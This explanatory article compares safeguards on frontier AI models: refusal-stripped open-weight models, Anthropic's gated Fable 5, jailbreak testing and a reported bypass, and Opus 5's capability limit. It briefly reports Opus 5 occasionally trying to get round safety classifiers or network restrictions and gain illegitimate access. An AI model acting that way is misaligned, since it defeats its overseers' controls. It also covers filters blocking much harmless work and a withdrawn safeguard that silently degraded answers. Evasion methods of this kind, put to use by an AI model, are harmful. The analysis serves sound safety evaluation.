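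Other counts are of similar size. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found more than 6,500 models in July 2026 under several labels that indicate missing safeguards. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the number at about 7,000 in November 2025. The categories differ, so the figures do not show a decline, and the number of uploads is weak evidence of how many people use the models. But Vicens, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, reported in January 2026 that researchers had found hundreds of running copies of open models with their guardrails removed.

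Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October it removed a model whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. The model was a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stokel-Walker found others with similar advertising still available in November, and Hugging Face did not explain why it had treated them differently. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andy Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

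Removing such uploads would inconvenience casual users, but anyone could easily strip the refusal training from the original again. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared eight AI companies in 2025 and recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open models of the seven that had released weights, including OpenAI. The harm a stripped copy can do therefore depends almost entirely on the model's capabilities.

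### More capable models, and who tests them

That ability has grown quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. UK AISI, its British counterpart, found that the same model trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that researchers think this is narrowing China's gap with the United States.

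The risk that gpt-oss adds has presumably shrunk, because an attacker can now download a more capable model. But developers of the newer models cannot rely on OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss. If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, an ability a company considers too dangerous to offer without restrictions may be freely available within a year.

Tse and colleagues regard testing a model's abilities after hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. They also want developers to consider other changes, such as merging models or adding hidden triggers, which OpenAI's study did not cover. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

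Developers have become more careful in other ways. Thinking Machines Lab, which asks both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, published an account of how it assessed Inkling. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners evaluated it, and published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability. Those scores are useful, but they do not show what the model can do after someone has trained it for attacks, which Wallace and colleagues thought developers should find out.

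Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best available. Anthropic, which also competes with Z.ai, published tests of the model in September, when the weights had already been public for weeks. GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate test, after Anthropic removed the model's safeguards, it complied with every harmful request.

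## Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5: a gated model beside a limited one

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on servers that it or its cloud partners run, so users cannot remove the filters around them. In June 2026 it relied on such filters to release Claude Fable 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts. The filters held up well against most testers but also blocked a great deal of harmless work. In July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it had deliberately not trained on hacking. This weakened only part of the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic put filters on it too.

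### Opus 4.7 and the first attempt at a limit

In early April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack). Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer models this strong to everyone later, and planned to test new safeguards on weaker models first.

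Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was the first of these. Anthropic says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability during training, which means reducing that ability but not others. It also added filters that block high-risk requests, and invited security professionals to apply for an exemption through a Cyber Verification Program. The model's general performance does not seem to have suffered much. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), it beat its predecessor and rival models from OpenAI and Google on a number of important tests.

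The experiment's effect is hard to judge. Anthropic did not describe its method in the announcement, and Mythos Preview was the stronger model in most respects, so the gap in hacking ability between the two models could have other causes. Anthropic reports that it took a simpler approach with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and avoided training them on hacking tasks.

### One set of weights, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released two models with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on their abilities and risks, describes the filters that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The filters cover hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building rival frontier models.

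The biology filter was partly a response to an exercise in which six biologists used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each biologist was paired with an expert in language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably help a well-funded group of experts develop a new biological weapon faster.

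For hacking, the gate works in three steps:

1. A probe, which is a small classifier, checks the model's activations on all traffic.
2. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.
3. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and a notice tells the user which model answered. Software that connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal and a reason, unless its developer has chosen automatic fallback.

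The simplest probes reduce the activations to a single score, much like a request's position along the refusal direction, and flag any request that scores above a threshold. Suppose three harmful requests score 6.4, 6.0 and 3.5, and three harmless ones score 3.8, 1.4 and 1.0. A threshold of 4 misses one harmful request. Lowering it to 3 catches all three but also flags a harmless one.

Anthropic preferred false alarms to misses. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that it blocks anyway, and says it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The effect depends on the kind of request. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

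| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, writing exploits | Block everything, until Anthropic can better identify honest users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
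| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow, apart from false alarms |

A professional who tests a client's network does much the same things as an attacker, so the second category contains a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic can relax the filters for people it trusts. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 without the hacking filters, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the hacking filters but without the biology and chemistry ones. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive filters for professionals in that field.

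### How well the gate held

When nobody tried to evade it, the gate flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It flagged them after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often made some progress first.

Anthropic then automated the evasion by having a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards try to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind each time it was blocked. It succeeded on 73 per cent of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with its ordinary filters, 57 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent against Fable 5.

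People also looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which opens up most or all hacking tasks at once, would be the most dangerous kind.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, or 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task |
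| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt an earlier method | An exploit for a Firefox flaw, plus some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks |

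The institute's result is probably the most informative, even though its testing was still under way at the release. Competition participants could not use automated attacks or rewind a conversation, while the institute's experts had both manual and automated methods. The experts did not get the model to complete long attacks reliably, but they got much further in days than the competitors had in about 1,000 hours. Another outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on single questions and none worked, which suggests that tests with known jailbreaks can make a gate look better than it is.

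Anthropic expects the gate's filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but does not describe the gate as unbreakable. It wants jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it can notice them before anyone uses them on a large scale. To help it notice them, it keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

### A bypass and a suspension

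Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July.

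The bypass seems to have been minor. When Anthropic repeated the tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The researchers had got past blocks in the safety margin, where Fable 5 blocks work that many other models will do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this reading, but comparing Fable 5 with other models is a sensible test of marginal risk, which OpenAI also considered for gpt-oss.

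Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The fix took less than three weeks and reached every user at once, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### False alarms

At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters fired in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Most of the flagged sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the filters caught every malicious session, a 5 per cent firing rate would mean 500 flagged sessions in every 10,000, of which 499 would be false alarms.

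The filters also affected users unevenly, which the average does not show. Someone using Fable 5 to write contracts might never trigger a filter, while a biologist triggered one almost every time, because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this choice on the grounds that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the filter. It also explains why dangerous and beneficial biology are hard to separate. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against.

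On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules for what the classifier allows and retraining it. Anthropic measured a drop of about 85 per cent in the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model. People could again ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

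Anthropic reported that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how many harmful requests it misses. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a fall in false alarms came from a better classifier or just a higher threshold.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Some testers also withheld their private questions because of the 30-day retention rule. This kind of gate therefore makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims about the model behind it.

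### The limit that users could not see

The most heated criticism concerned a safeguard that Anthropic dropped within two days. When Fable 5 detected work on building frontier language models, Anthropic originally made its answers deliberately worse without telling the user, instead of having it refuse or fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind, and quotes the methods it listed: changing the prompt, steering the model's activations, or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

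Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought the hidden safeguard broke the basic expectation that a tool either does what a user asks or openly refuses. Their objection seems right. A researcher who knows a model is weak at a task can look elsewhere, but with the safeguard hidden, they might have trusted a poor answer or wrongly concluded that the model was bad at the task. On 11 June Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

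Although it looked like a capability limit, the hidden safeguard was a gate, since anyone who evaded detection would have received the full answer.

### What Opus 5 could still do

Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July at half the price of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company "intentionally avoided" training the model on hacking tasks. This is a weaker measure than filtering a subject out of the pretraining data, because Opus 5's pretraining data presumably still included a great deal about computer security, and the model certainly learned to program.

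The table compares it with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, all with their filters off. The figures come mainly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts that gave a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
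| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: simulated attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The July system card appears to misreport Opus 4.8's score on the first row, giving 38.5 per cent where the June card gives 61.5. The two add up to 100, so the July figure is probably the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 found nothing. If so, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by a large margin, but by much less than Anthropic's July comparison implies.

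Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. In the Firefox test, which separates the two skills well, each model made 250 attempts to turn known crashes into attacks. Opus 5 gained at least some control over the browser, enough for partial credit, in 218 attempts and completed the exploit in 131 of those (60 per cent). Mythos 5 gained at least that much control in 225 attempts and completed the exploit in 221 (98 per cent).

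Yet the limit seems less effective when Opus 5 is compared with Opus 4.8, which also had no hacking practice. Opus 5 wrote six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and its ExploitBench total was 99, up from 2 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the rise to general improvement, which is plausible because hacking has much in common with ordinary programming.

The limit had little visible effect in one set of outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute had early versions of Opus 5 attack three simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 took over the easiest network in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second network with some basic defences, it got one step further than any previous model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. These networks contain known weaknesses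 such as old software and reused passwords, so breaking in may depend less on writing new exploits.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the missing practice. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes part of the gap to it. But Opus 5 is a cheaper model that Anthropic does not rank above Fable 5 overall, and nobody outside the company can compare it with a version that had the practice. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built the model.

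### A limited model with a gate of its own

Anthropic did not rely on Opus 5's limit and gave it the same two-stage gate as Fable 5. The main exception is that Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code. The gate still blocks network attacks, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the user normally has only the finished software. Anthropic expected this gate to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's, and reported that it caught nearly as many harmful requests.

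The exception is based on the idea that people who have the source code are usually the ones who maintain it. This is a rough guide at best, because much of the world's most important software is open source, so attackers can read it too, and Anthropic acknowledges that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons. The rule makes more sense alongside the test results, because Opus 5 can locate a flaw for an attacker but is less able to turn it into an attack, and the gate blocks requests to try.

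Outside testers had little success against this gate. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on it and completed one task, using a method it did not expect to work on others. Two other firms completed none. More surprisingly, when Anthropic's own staff used Opus 5, the model itself occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a job. These attempts, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic monitored.

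Opus 5 is much less limited in biology. It did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic has other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger, particularly on long research projects, and so gives Opus 5 the lighter biology filters of Opus 4.8. Since July, Fable 5's blocked biology requests have also gone to Opus 5, which gives honest users better answers than before. But a fallback protects people only to the extent that the second model is less dangerous than the first, and here the difference may be small.

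### The trade-off in numbers

A simple model shows when a gate is the better choice and when a limit is. It counts only the harm beyond what the fallback model already allows:

total for a gated model = p × H + cost of false alarms

total for a limited model = L + cost of the missing ability

Here p is the chance that the gate fails, H is the harm possible with the full model behind the gate, and L is the harm possible with the limited model without a gate. All the numbers that follow are invented. In the starting case, p is 0.05, H is 100 and L is 10, and legitimate users lose 4 to false alarms or 2 to the missing ability.

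| Case | Gated model | Limited model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 × 100 + 4 = 9 | 10 + 2 = 12 | Gate |
| The gate fails more often (p = 0.15) | 15 + 4 = 19 | 12 | Limit |
| False alarms cost 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 12 | Limit |
| The limited model is more capable than hoped (L = 60) | 9 | 60 + 2 = 62 | Gate |
| The gate fails more often, and users badly need the missing ability (cost 10) | 19 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Gate |

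The two choices are equal when

p = (L + cost of the missing ability − cost of false alarms) / H

which is (10 + 2 − 4) / 100 = 0.08 in the starting case. A gate that fails less often than this is the better choice.

Theft changes the result because a thief who copies the weights leaves the filters behind. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of theft, and it is independent of the gate's failure, the chance that someone gets the full model is

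1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

The gated total rises to 9.75 + 4 = 13.75, so the limited model is better, with a total of 12. The limited model's total stays the same because L is already based on the assumption that attackers can use everything the model has, though a thief who retrained a stolen copy could raise L.

In June, Anthropic judged that a well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think that any state was making this a priority. Anthropic could close the bypass that Amazon found, but it could not take back a stolen copy. Limiting a model's capabilities protects against theft only if the developer does not also keep an unlimited model. Releasing Opus 5 therefore did not reduce this risk, because the weights of Mythos 5 are still on the servers.

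The test results give a rough idea of L for Opus 5. If harm were proportional to the number of working Firefox exploits, L would be 131 / 221 of H, or 59 per cent. Leaving out the drawbacks for users, a limited model without a gate would be safer only if Fable 5's gate failed more than 59 per cent of the time. With the complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, the figure is 4 / 13, or 31 per cent, and with the institute's simulated networks it is close to 100 per cent. Counts of exploits are a poor measure of harm, but all three figures suggest that this limit would have been a bad substitute for a gate.

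The limit works better when added to a gate. With L at 60, a gate that fails 5 per cent of the time reduces the expected harm to 0.05 × 60 = 3. If the gate fires 85 per cent less often, the loss from false alarms might fall from 4 to 0.6. Adding 2 for the missing ability gives a total of 5.6, compared with 9 for the gated model in the starting case and 62 for this limited model without a gate.

The model leaves out a good deal. In practice, p is not fixed, because attackers can keep trying and the developer can keep making repairs. Trusted access also adds the risk that an approved customer could misuse Mythos 5 or lose control of an account. Some users want the more capable model regardless of the subject.

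### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Opus 5 as a way to get most of Fable 5's performance with far more permissive filters. He adds that, despite its lower price, it often costs more than half as much as Fable 5 to run on benchmarks. Opus 5 also has no data retention requirement for general users. Anthropic used a similar combination for Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model that received no targeted hacking training and had the lighter filters of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

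Anthropic has also continued its gated line. Its next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were again public and restricted versions with shared abilities. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored well above Opus 5 on almost all its hacking tests. After disclosing incidents in which models had behaved unexpectedly during such tests, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low".

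Fable 5.2, the current version, still has filters for hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the system automatically sends many queries in these fields to less capable models. The gate has to improve as the model behind it becomes more capable. If H doubles to 200 in the starting case, the failure rate at which the limited model becomes the better choice falls from 8 to 4 per cent.
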